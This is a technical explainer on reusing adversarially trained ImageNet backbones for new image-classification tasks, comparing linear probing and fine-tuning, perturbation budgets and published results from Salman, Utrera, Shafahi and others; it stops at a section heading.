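# Transferring adversarially robust ImageNet backbones to new vision tasks

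## Robust backbones and the ways to reuse them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Engineers usually build one by taking a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and replacing its final classification layer with a new one for the labels they care about, such as aircraft models or bird species. The part they keep is the backbone, and the new problem is the downstream task. This practice, called transfer learning, needs fewer labelled images and less computing time than training from scratch, because the backbone already turns pixels into a list of numbers (its features) from which a simple layer can often predict the new classes.

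Most published backbones are standard backbones, trained on unmodified photographs. Robust backbones are produced by adversarial training, which means altering each image, within a fixed limit, to increase the network's error as much as possible, and then training the network on the altered image. The original motive was security, but *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) added a second by reporting that robust backbones often give higher accuracy on ordinary downstream images too.

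### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In an example from Salman and colleagues, an ImageNet network correctly labels a photograph of a pig, but labels it "airliner" once they add a pattern too faint for a person to notice. An attacker who has the network can compute such a pattern using the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value, then shifts every value in the direction that raises the loss.

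The perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 4. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

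Budgets in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms do not convert exactly. An ImageNet network commonly takes 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. A change of ℓ2 length 3 spread evenly over these values alters each by about 2/255, which matches the rough equivalence that Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give in *Adversarial Training for Free!* But an ℓ2 attacker need not spread the change evenly, so resistance under one norm does not guarantee resistance under the other.

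Clean accuracy is measured on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy on the same kind of images under a stated attack, norm and budget. The two can differ widely. Shafahi and colleagues measured 76.04% clean accuracy on ImageNet for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network widely used in this literature. Its accuracy fell to 0.04% under a 100-step gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

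Robust accuracy should be reported with the name of the attack, because the figure depends on which attack is used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust ResNet-101 with 71.0% clean accuracy on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. On the same images and at the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy is 46.5% against a 100-step attack and 42.2% against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks.

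### From ordinary to adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss L small over images x with labels y, drawn from the data D:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

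This min-max form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss on this image. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss small even under that perturbation. When ε is zero, δ must also be zero, and the second formula reduces to the first. As ε grows, the network has to give the right answer across a wider region around every training image.

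Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training iteration under an ℓ∞ budget runs as follows. The trainer draws a batch of images and shifts each to a random point within the budget. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, and a backward pass gives its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each pixel value then moves by a small fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. In symbols, with Π for that last correction:

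$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

After K such steps the trainer freezes the perturbed images, keeps their original labels, and makes one normal weight update on them.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, guarantees that updating on a fixed perturbed image lowers the min-max objective if the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, and when they restarted the PGD attack 100,000 times on single images, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. These results are good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient attacks would not find much worse perturbations than PGD does. However, they come from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images.

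Each attack step in adversarial training needs its own forward and backward pass through the whole network, so K-step training takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. Salman and colleagues used three steps of size 2ε/3 for their ImageNet models, so their training took about four times the computation. Shafahi and colleagues cite an earlier ImageNet model that needed 30 steps and 128 GPUs. Their own faster method reuses the gradients from each weight update to update the perturbation as well. It trained a ResNet-50 at ℓ∞ 4/255 in about 50 hours on four GPUs, where two-step PGD took 174 hours. The PGD model had higher clean accuracy (64.1% against 60.2%) and higher robust accuracy (36.3% against 31.8%).

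A year later, *Fast is better than free* (2020) cut adversarial training on ImageNet to hours by using a single attack step from a random start. Computation is still a constraint, though. *Generalist++* (2025) reduces the attack from ten steps to three in its ImageNet experiments to save computation, and the four strong classifiers that Reznik and colleagues examined were all trained with three-step attacks, three of them over 300 passes through the data. Reusing a robust backbone could avoid repeating this training for each task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) expresses the hope of training a model adversarially once, then carrying its robustness to new tasks with little extra computation. Its proof that this can work covers a simplified network on artificial data, not photographs.

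### The price in ImageNet accuracy

Robust pretraining also lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet itself. Salman and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 at ten levels of ε, keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. Six of the ten show how clean accuracy changes with ε.

| ℓ2 budget ε in pretraining | Clean ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.80% |
| 0.1 | 74.78% |
| 0.5 | 73.16% |
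| 1 | 70.43% |
| 3 | 62.83% |
| 5 | 56.13% |

The network loses only a fifth of a point of accuracy at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.05, but 13 points at ε = 3. The accuracy of the ℓ∞ versions also falls as the budget grows, from 63.86% at ε = 4/255 to 54.53% at ε = 8/255.

Larger networks lose less accuracy from robust training. Going from ε = 0 to ε = 3 lowers the accuracy of the small ResNet-18 by nearly 17 points, but that of a ResNet-50 with layers four times as wide by about 8. This fits the argument by Mądry and colleagues that a boundary separating whole neighbourhoods of images is more complicated than one separating single points, and so takes more capacity to represent. Under a strong attack, their smallest networks ended up predicting the same class for every image.

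Those ImageNet figures date from 2020, and robust models have improved a good deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 30 robust ImageNet models at ℓ∞ 4/255 with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The robust models average 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.12% on clean images, the latter 8.52 points below their ordinary counterparts. The most robust model, which uses the large transformer Swin-L, reaches 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy. Many of the ordinary baselines come from older training recipes, so the gap to a well-tuned modern network is probably wider. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024.

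### Which weights, and which images

Every form of transfer to a new classification task begins with a new final layer. One then chooses which weights to update and, independently, which images to train them on.

Linear probing, which Salman and colleagues call fixed-feature transfer, updates only the new layer and freezes the backbone's weights. Their version still let the batch-normalisation statistics, running averages used to rescale the signals inside the network, adapt to the new images, so the backbone was not entirely fixed. Other people's code is worth checking for the same behaviour.

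Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained backbone and updates all the weights. Partial fine-tuning updates only some of the layers. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* by dividing a network into 17 blocks and retraining the last one, then the last two, and so on back to the first.

Each of these modes can use a standard loss on unmodified downstream images or an adversarial loss on downstream images perturbed with PGD at every iteration. "Full" refers to the weights being updated, and "standard" and "adversarial" refer to the training images. Standard full fine-tuning of a robust backbone therefore updates every weight and uses no adversarial examples after pretraining.

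| Mode | Weights that change | Downstream training images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probing | New final layer | Unmodified |
| Adversarial linear probing | New final layer | Perturbed |
| Standard partial fine-tuning | New final layer and last blocks of the backbone | Unmodified |
| Adversarial partial fine-tuning | New final layer and last blocks of the backbone | Perturbed |
| Standard full fine-tuning | All | Unmodified |
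| Adversarial full fine-tuning | All | Perturbed |

Standard linear probing takes by far the least compute. Without random cropping or flipping, the engineer can run each image through the backbone once, store the features and train the last layer on them. Adversarial linear probing can't reuse stored features this way, because every attack step has to send a gradient back through the frozen backbone to the pixels. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning takes up to ten times as long as standard fine-tuning. It also reports that training with a one-step attack takes a quarter of the time PGD needs and lowers robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 points at ε = 4 and 1.39 points at ε = 8.

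### Two goals that come apart

People reuse robust backbones either to improve clean accuracy on the downstream task or to keep robust accuracy there, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

Suppose a hypothetical recycling plant wants to sort photographs of waste into ten materials. With a standard backbone and standard full fine-tuning, its engineers get 91% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy against PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255. When they fine-tune a robust backbone in the same way, they get 93% and 1%. The switch reduces sorting errors but gives almost no protection against someone tampering with the image files. If the engineers instead freeze the robust backbone and train only the last layer, they get 84% clean and 35% robust accuracy. This brings the plant closer to resisting tampering, but it makes more sorting errors than it did with the standard backbone.

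Clean and robust accuracy can favor different backbones. Shafahi and colleagues froze standard and robust ImageNet backbones, trained new final layers on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and attacked the resulting models with 20-step PGD at ℓ∞ 5/255. The standard backbone gave 90.49% clean and 0.01% robust accuracy, while the robust one gave 88.33% and 22.66%.

Robust accuracy can also mislead on its own, so any comparison needs clean accuracy too. A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10% on ten equally common classes, and no attack can lower that score. Worst-case robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. A rise in robust accuracy therefore sometimes reflects little more than a rise in clean accuracy.

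For a practitioner the decisions come in roughly this order:

1. Settle whether anyone could tamper with the images. If not, clean accuracy is the only test, and a robust backbone is one more candidate to try beside a standard one.
2. If tampering is a concern, fix the norm, the budget and the attack for the downstream task before comparing backbones.
3. Choose the backbone: its architecture, and the norm and ε of its pretraining. This need not involve any pretraining, because Salman and colleagues released their models, including ResNet-50 at nine non-zero ℓ2 budgets and five ℓ∞ budgets.
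4. Choose which weights to update, given the number of labelled images and how far the new task lies from ImageNet.
5. Choose between a standard and an adversarial loss. The second multiplies the training bill, so it is worth finding out first how much robustness a cheaper mode leaves in place.
6. Measure clean accuracy on held-out downstream images, and robust accuracy as well if step 2 applied, next to a standard backbone of the same architecture that has had equally careful tuning.

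## Whether a robust backbone raises ordinary accuracy

The main evidence that robust backbones improve clean accuracy on new tasks comes from two 2020 studies. The size of the gains they found depends heavily on which weights are updated in training on the new task, how many labelled images there are and what the images look like. A 2019 study found losses instead.

### Gains on 12 datasets

Salman and colleagues transferred standard and robust ImageNet networks to 12 classification datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. They used ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50-2 and WideResNet-50-4, the last two being versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. For each dataset, they used grid search to choose the best architecture, training settings and, for the robust networks, ε. They then repeated the transfer ten times with new random seeds and averaged the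 results, because there were more robust networks to choose from and so a greater chance that one would score well by luck.

| Dataset | Linear probing: standard | Linear probing: robust | Full fine-tuning: standard | Full fine-tuning: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Birdsnap | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
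| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Caltech-101 | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |

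Under linear probing, the median accuracy gain is 2.7 points. The gains are far larger on the two CIFAR datasets, whose photographs are only 32 pixels square, with 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. Under full fine-tuning, the median gain falls to 0.7 points and the CIFAR-100 gain falls to 3.

After full fine-tuning, the standard and robust backbones score within 0.2 points of each other on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets. Microsoft's blog post on the same experiments, *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, reports a different winner on three of these datasets, with the standard backbone ahead on Aircraft and the robust one ahead on Flowers and Pets. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Salman and colleagues called the improvement marginal, with many datasets gaining less than half a point.

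Which weights are updated affects accuracy more than which backbone is used. A standard backbone with full fine-tuning beats a robust backbone with linear probing on all 12 datasets, by 1.4 points (Caltech-256) to 42 points (Aircraft). A robust backbone is therefore most useful when the weights must stay frozen, for instance because several tasks share one backbone.

These gains also depend on choosing ε well, and a poor choice can lower accuracy by more than a good one would raise it. On Pets, a linear probe on ResNet-50 scores 90.92% with the standard backbone and 82.54% with the one pretrained at an ℓ2 budget of ε = 3.

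### ImageNet accuracy still counts

Kornblith, Shlens and Le found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also transfer better, which gave engineers good reason to pick the most accurate backbone. Robust backbones are an exception, because they are less accurate on ImageNet than standard ones but sometimes transfer better. Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each help transfer when the other is held fixed, but that raising robustness usually lowers accuracy.

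This was tested on six further architectures, from the large DenseNet-161 to the small MNASNet. Each was trained once normally and once robustly at ε = 3, then fully fine-tuned. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for none, measured how well a straight line predicts downstream accuracy from ImageNet accuracy. On CIFAR-10, R² was 0.97 for the robust networks and 0.79 for the standard ones. So among networks trained at the same ε, ImageNet accuracy is again a useful guide to which one to pick.

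The claim that the fit is tighter for robust networks has weaker support. Each R² comes from only six points, and the robust networks have the higher R² on three of the seven datasets tested this way. On Pets, for example, R² is 0.72 for the robust networks and 0.87 for the standard ones.

The same results are a useful check on the main claim because they come from different architectures. All six are more accurate with robust pretraining on both CIFAR datasets, although the smallest gain is only 0.1 points. On the other five datasets (Caltech-101, Caltech-256, Cars, Flowers and Pets), the robust version is less accurate in 29 of 30 comparisons. Smaller budgets might have done better, since 3 is larger than the best budget for most of these datasets, but the experiment is not evidence of a gain outside CIFAR.

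### Small datasets and unfamiliar images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, varied the amount of downstream data. They used four published ResNet-50 backbones: one standard, one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and two trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They retrained the final layer and the last zero, one, three or nine blocks on unmodified images, using from 100 images to the whole training set. Across six target datasets, with an average of 15 random seeds per setting, they fine-tuned 14,400 models.

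Retraining three blocks gave the best results overall. The table shows how many points the ℓ2 backbone then gained over the standard one.

| Target | 400 images | 3,200 images | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +4.81 | +3.79 | +0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | +3.17 | +5.45 | +0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | +3.29 | +1.46 | +0.21 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | +6.19 | +1.73 | +0.23 |
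| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | +19.20 | +8.26 | +0.28 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | +24.67 | +11.24 | +0.69 |

The largest gains are on SVHN and KMNIST, the two targets that Utrera and colleagues consider least like ImageNet. With 400 training images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the robust backbone raises accuracy from 37.30% to 61.97%. It also learns faster. With 3,200 images, it is ahead on all six targets after both 11 and 21 passes through the data.

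The robust backbone's advantage nearly disappears with the whole training set. Each of those figures comes from a single run, so gains of a few tenths of a point could be noise. Transfer itself may not be worthwhile with that much data, since a ResNet-50 trained from scratch beat both transferred models on SVHN, KMNIST and MNIST, although it could update all its weights while some of theirs were frozen.

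Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. First, every backbone was fine-tuned with the same learning rate of 0.1, which may have suited some better than others. Second, all six targets consist of small images enlarged to ImageNet size, and enlarging seems to favour robust backbones. When Salman and colleagues shrank the Food photographs to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, a linear probe reached 46.45% accuracy on the ε = 3 ResNet-50 and 36.46% on the standard one. On the original photographs, the standard backbone did better, with 65.49% against 58.90%.

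Part of the gain may not require adversarial training. Utrera and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet-50 on images with random Gaussian noise, and it kept an ImageNet accuracy of 74.02%. It transferred better than the standard backbone to all six targets, but less well than the adversarially trained backbones. Anyone who wants only clean accuracy could try pretraining with noise first, since it needs no extra passes through the network.

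### The disagreement over CIFAR

Shafahi and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2019. In their linear probes, the robust backbone scored about two points lower than the standard one on CIFAR-10 and four points lower on CIFAR-100.

Utrera and colleagues respond that this robust backbone had an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255, whereas theirs, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, beats the standard one. But their own results are evidence against the choice of norm as the explanation. With the whole training set, their ℓ∞ 4/255 backbone is also more accurate than the standard one, at 95.60% versus 95.36% on CIFAR-10 and 79.51% versus 78.49% on CIFAR-100. Their 8/255 backbone is less accurate than the standard one on both datasets, so the 5/255 budget may still have been too large.

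However, that comparison involves retraining three blocks, while Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layer. Salman and colleagues provide a closer match, with linear probes on ℓ∞ backbones. On CIFAR-10, their standard ResNet-50 scores 78.16%, while the robust versions score 93.35% at a budget of 4/255 and 93.68% at 8/255. Robust backbones therefore score about 15 points higher at budgets on either side of 5/255, so neither the norm nor the budget explains the disagreement.

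The standard baselines differ just as much. In the main set of linear probes by Salman and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 scores 79.61% on CIFAR-10 and 57.94% on CIFAR-100. Shafahi and colleagues got 90.49% and 72.84% with the same architecture. Against those stronger baselines, the advantage of the best robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues falls from 15 points to 4 on CIFAR-10 and from 21 to 7 on CIFAR-100.

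The comparison is rough because the two groups prepared their images and trained their final layers differently, and neither tested which difference matters. Still, it suggests that a weak standard baseline inflates the largest gains in the literature. An engineer who sees a 20-point improvement from switching backbones should first try to improve the standard probe.

### One network behind much of the gain

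Outside CIFAR, much of the linear-probing gain comes from one architecture, WideResNet-50-4. Salman and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, which is visible only in their appendix tables, which list every architecture and budget separately. The next table compares the best robust network with the best standard one, first among all four architectures and then without WideResNet-50-4. The gains in the first column differ slightly from those above because they come from different random seeds.

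| Dataset | Gain, all four architectures | Gain without WideResNet-50-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +5.45 | +3.14 |
| Birdsnap | +2.37 | +0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | +14.22 | +13.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | +20.94 | +20.47 |
| Caltech-101 | +2.64 | +1.68 |
| Caltech-256 | +2.30 | +0.56 |
| Cars | +6.04 | +2.65 |
| DTD | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| Flowers | −0.06 | −0.64 |
| Food | +3.46 | +0.15 |
| Pets | +0.22 | +0.04 |
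| SUN397 | +2.83 | −0.75 |

Without that network, seven of the 12 differences are smaller than one point. Even these figures are biased toward the robust networks, because they compare the best of 27 robust networks with the best of only three standard ones.

On SUN397, the robust versions of ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50-2 are less accurate than the standard versions at every budget, and the robust ResNet-50 at best matches its standard version. Robust training raises WideResNet-50-4's accuracy from 55.92% to 58.75% at ε = 0.01, the smallest budget tested. On Food, it raises WideResNet-50-4's accuracy from 65.04% to 69.26% at the same budget, but none of the other three models gains even half a point at any budget.

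An ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.01 lets the attacker change one colour value in the whole image by only about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale, or all of them by less than a hundredth of one step. Raising ε from 0 to 0.01 changes the average linear-probing accuracy over the 12 datasets by −0.3 points for ResNet-18, +0.8 for ResNet-50 and −1.0 for WideResNet-50-2, but by +4.7 for WideResNet-50-4. That network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises from 57.68% to 72.88%, although its ImageNet accuracy barely changes (77.91% to 78.02%). With full fine-tuning, its CIFAR-100 accuracy rises less, from 85.99% to 88.70%, while the other three networks gain less than half a point.

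Very wide networks may benefit from tiny perturbations that do nothing for narrower ones. Or the WideResNet-50-4 models may differ in something besides ε, which would make the standard checkpoint (the saved weights of the ε = 0 network) an unfair control. The robust checkpoints are the ones with odd results. The standard one scores 57.68% on CIFAR-100, in line with the other three standard networks, which score between 54.58% and 60.14%.

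Salman and colleagues say they used the same training procedure for all their models, which favours the first explanation. But they also write in the main text that they lacked the computing power to train WideResNet-50-4 at every budget, yet they report results for all nine in the appendix. They may have trained some of these models later, and something may have changed in between. Neither the paper nor Microsoft's post explains the jump.

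The ten trials per result do not show whether the control is fair, because they appear to repeat only the transfer and not the pretraining. Anyone can repeat the linear probes to catch a mistake in the original evaluation, since Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), a public collection of these checkpoints, includes WideResNet-50-4 at ε = 0.01. Checking the control would require pretraining the network again, several times, using the adversarial training code with ε set to zero.

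The CIFAR gains do not depend on WideResNet-50-4. With ResNet-18, the smallest of the four networks, switching from a standard to a robust backbone raises linear-probing accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 54.58% to 73.91%. For larger photographs of everyday objects and scenes, though, the evidence for a gain of more than about one percentage point will remain weak until someone explains the WideResNet-50-4 results.

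### Does width help?

Salman and colleagues also report that robust backbones transfer better as their layers get wider, while standard ones level off or get worse. Microsoft's post repeats the claim and adds that the gap tends to grow with width. If this were right, the advantage of robust pretraining should increase in larger networks.

The evidence consists of three widths of ResNet-50, with ResNet-18 for reference. At ε = 0.01, linear-probing accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 60.06% to 59.52% when the layers double in width, then rises to 72.88% when they double again. On Food, it falls from 65.39% to 64.06%, then rises to 69.26%. All the improvement at this budget comes from the widest network, WideResNet-50-4, whose results are in question.

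At ε = 3, accuracy grows more steadily with width, but the gains are small. CIFAR-100 accuracy rises from 79.43% to 80.61% to 81.08%, and SUN397 accuracy from 49.30% to 50.16% to 52.21%. The standard networks also improve with width on SUN397, from 54.69% to 55.57% to 55.92%, so they do not always level off.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Salman and colleagues objected that four data points were too few for a general conclusion. The reviewer also noted that wider networks are more complex, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of width from that of overall size, and suggested comparing networks of different widths but equal complexity. For now, the width claim justifies including a wide robust network among the candidates, but not adopting one without testing it.

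### Newer networks and other kinds of image

All these transfer results come from convolutional networks of 2020 or earlier. Robust models have since become more accurate on ImageNet, and if accuracy predicts transfer at a fixed ε, they should transfer better. But standard models have also improved, and we can't tell from the ImageNet gap Bunzel measured which kind of backbone would now be more accurate on a new task.

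The kind of image also matters. The two 2020 studies together cover 16 datasets, none of which contains medical scans or satellite images. Such images are unlike ImageNet and often have few labels, and Utrera and colleagues saw the largest gains under those two conditions. But their examples were digits and characters, whose thick strokes remain clear when a tiny image is enlarged. The result could be the opposite for scans in which the diagnosis depends on a faint, fine detail, so a hospital would need to compare the robust and standard backbones on its own images.

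## Choosing the perturbation budget and norm

Published robust backbones were pretrained with different perturbation budgets (ε), and the best budget for one dataset can be a poor choice for another. Salman and colleagues trained linear probes on ResNet-50 backbones pretrained at ten ℓ2 budgets, including zero. On three of their datasets, accuracy changed with ε in three different ways.

| ℓ2 budget ε in pretraining | CIFAR-10 | Aircraft | Pets |
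|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 79.61% | 37.27% | 90.92% |
| 0.03 | 82.07% | 37.91% | 91.27% |
| 0.1 | 85.35% | 38.79% | 91.05% |
| 0.5 | 91.10% | 41.64% | 89.57% |
| 1 | 92.86% | 41.83% | 87.84% |
| 3 | 94.77% | 39.32% | 82.54% |
| 5 | 94.16% | 37.65% | 76.69% |

CIFAR-10 accuracy rises by 15 points up to ε = 3. On Pets, tiny budgets barely change accuracy and large ones reduce it, by 14 points at ε = 5. Aircraft accuracy peaks at ε = 1 and falls almost back to its starting level by ε = 5. ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50-2 also peak on Aircraft at an intermediate budget (ε = 0.5), so the pattern is not specific to one network.

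Among the other nine datasets, accuracy peaks at ε = 3 on CIFAR-100, 1 on Caltech-101 and 0.5 on Cars. It peaks at 0.1 or below on the remaining six, and on Flowers the standard backbone is most accurate. These exact optima are not very reliable. On Cars, for instance, accuracy goes from 44.98% to 43.56% to 46.74% as ε rises from 0.01 to 0.03 to 0.05, which looks like noise.

Mean accuracy across the ten non-CIFAR datasets stays between 66.7% and 67.8% at every budget from 0 to 0.5, then drops to 66.0% at ε = 1, 61.6% at ε = 3 and 58.1% at ε = 5. For ordinary photographs, trying budgets up to about 0.5 therefore risks little accuracy, while going beyond 1 risks much more. A budget of 0.5 also achieves three quarters of the possible gain on CIFAR-10, so it is a reasonable first guess for an unfamiliar dataset.

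The best budget also depends on which weights are trained. Under linear probing, ResNet-50's accuracy on Aircraft peaks at ε = 1. That peak disappears with full fine-tuning, where the network scores 84.16% at ε = 1 and 85.62% with the standard backbone. A poorly chosen budget also does less harm with full fine-tuning. On Pets, pretraining at ε = 5 lowers accuracy by 5 points after full fine-tuning, compared with 14 under linear probing. This dependence probably explains why Salman and colleagues name 1 as the best budget for CIFAR-100. Their most accurate fully fine-tuned network uses ε = 1, but under linear probing all four architectures peak at 3.

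Larger networks lose less accuracy as the perturbation budget grows. Raising ε from 0 to 3 lowers linear-probing accuracy on Pets by 13 points for ResNet-18, 8 for ResNet-50 and 5 for WideResNet-50-4.

### The granularity hypothesis

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best ε depends on how fine the differences between classes are. They illustrate this with an artificial dataset of black images in two classes. In one class every pixel is zero, and in the other the top-left pixel has brightness δ:

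$$x_{0,0} = \delta\, y, \qquad x_{i,j} = 0 \ \text{elsewhere}, \qquad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The ℓ2 distance between the two classes is exactly δ. A standard backbone should allow perfect classification however small δ is, because the two images differ and its training did not teach it to ignore the difference. A robust backbone has learned to give nearly the same output for any two images closer than ε, so if δ is smaller than ε, the final layer receives nearly the same input for both classes. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, δ cannot exceed 1, and a backbone pretrained at ε = 3 should fail to separate the classes. Tasks that depend on finer distinctions would therefore need smaller budgets.

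The example explains why a large ε can hurt, but not why a robust backbone would do better than a standard one, because ε = 0 is never worse than any other budget on the one-pixel dataset. The 15-point rise on CIFAR-10 therefore needs another explanation.

Real photographs also lie much farther apart than the example suggests. Two 224 × 224 colour images whose values typically differ by 0.1 are about 39 apart in ℓ2 distance, 13 times the budget of ε = 3. Raw distance between images therefore cannot limit accuracy on Pets, so the hypothesis must concern the details that distinguish breeds, such as coat texture, which a small perturbation might erase or imitate. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that they have no numerical measure of granularity for such details.

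### Shrinking every photograph

They used resolution as a rough substitute. As with the Food photographs earlier, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, then repeated the linear probes. If small budgets work best because of fine detail, removing that detail should raise the best budget. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Original images: standard | Original images: best result (ε) | Shrunk images: standard | Shrunk images: best result (ε) |
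|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.27% (0.03) | 53.98% | 70.16% (1) |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 49.19% (0.1) | 13.85% | 23.08% (1) |
| Flowers | 91.28% | 91.28% (0) | 66.65% | 78.31% (3) |
| SUN397 | 54.69% | 54.82% (0.01) | 23.62% | 33.90% (3) |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 41.83% (1) | 15.87% | 28.59% (3) |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% (3) | 79.63% | 94.81% (3) |

After the images are shrunk to 32 pixels wide, the best budget is at least 1 on all 12 datasets and 3 on nine of them. CIFAR-10 serves as a control because its images were already that size, and its results barely change. Since shrinking changes only the resolution, the experiment is good evidence that resolution affects which budget works best.

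The result on shrunk Pets images is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Salman and colleagues argue that enlarging a small image copies each pixel several times and so increases the distance between classes. This is true of CIFAR images compared with their 32 × 32 originals. But the Pets photographs started at full size, and replacing each block of pixels with its average can only reduce the distance between two photographs or leave it unchanged. The best budget still rises, even though the classes are no farther apart than before.

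A simpler reading is that standard backbones depend on sharp detail and lose more accuracy without it. On Pets, the standard backbone loses 37 points when the images are shrunk, but the ε = 3 backbone loses only 13. Utrera and colleagues got a similar result on Caltech-101 after fine-tuning three blocks. When they lowered the resolution to 32 × 32, the robust backbone scored 83.7% and the standard one 79.1%. When they instead filtered out the highest 14% or so of spatial frequencies, the scores were 85.3% and 80.7%. The lead is 4.6 points in both cases, although filtering involves no enlargement. They don't list scores for the unaltered photographs alongside these, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the lost detail.

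A competing explanation is the dataset's distance from ImageNet. In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained only the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 and of a robust one pretrained at ℓ2 ε = 3. On SVHN, the robust backbone had 76.90% accuracy and the standard one 50.46%. On Stanford Dogs, whose images come from ImageNet, the robust backbone had 66.25% and the standard one 88.39%. When they ranked the datasets by estimated distance from ImageNet, the robust backbone did relatively better on more distant ones.

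In that comparison the distant datasets are also the ones with tiny images, so it cannot separate the effect of distance from that of image size. A second experiment by Terzi and colleagues, who pretrained on CIFAR-100 and transferred to other datasets of small images, comes closer. The robust backbone was less accurate than the standard one on the similar CIFAR-10 (74.47% against 80.18%) and more accurate on SVHN (70.61% against 55.60%). All three datasets have 32 × 32 images, so image size cannot account for the reversal. Shrinking a photograph also makes it less like the sharp pictures in ImageNet, so distance could explain part of the Pets result as well.

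Whichever explanation is right, larger budgets are worth including in the search when images are small, blurred or unfamiliar. The potential gain is again smaller with full fine-tuning. On the shrunk Pets photographs, the best robust ResNet-50 beats the standard one by 1.4 points with full fine-tuning, compared with 16 with linear probing.

### Converting budgets between sizes and norms

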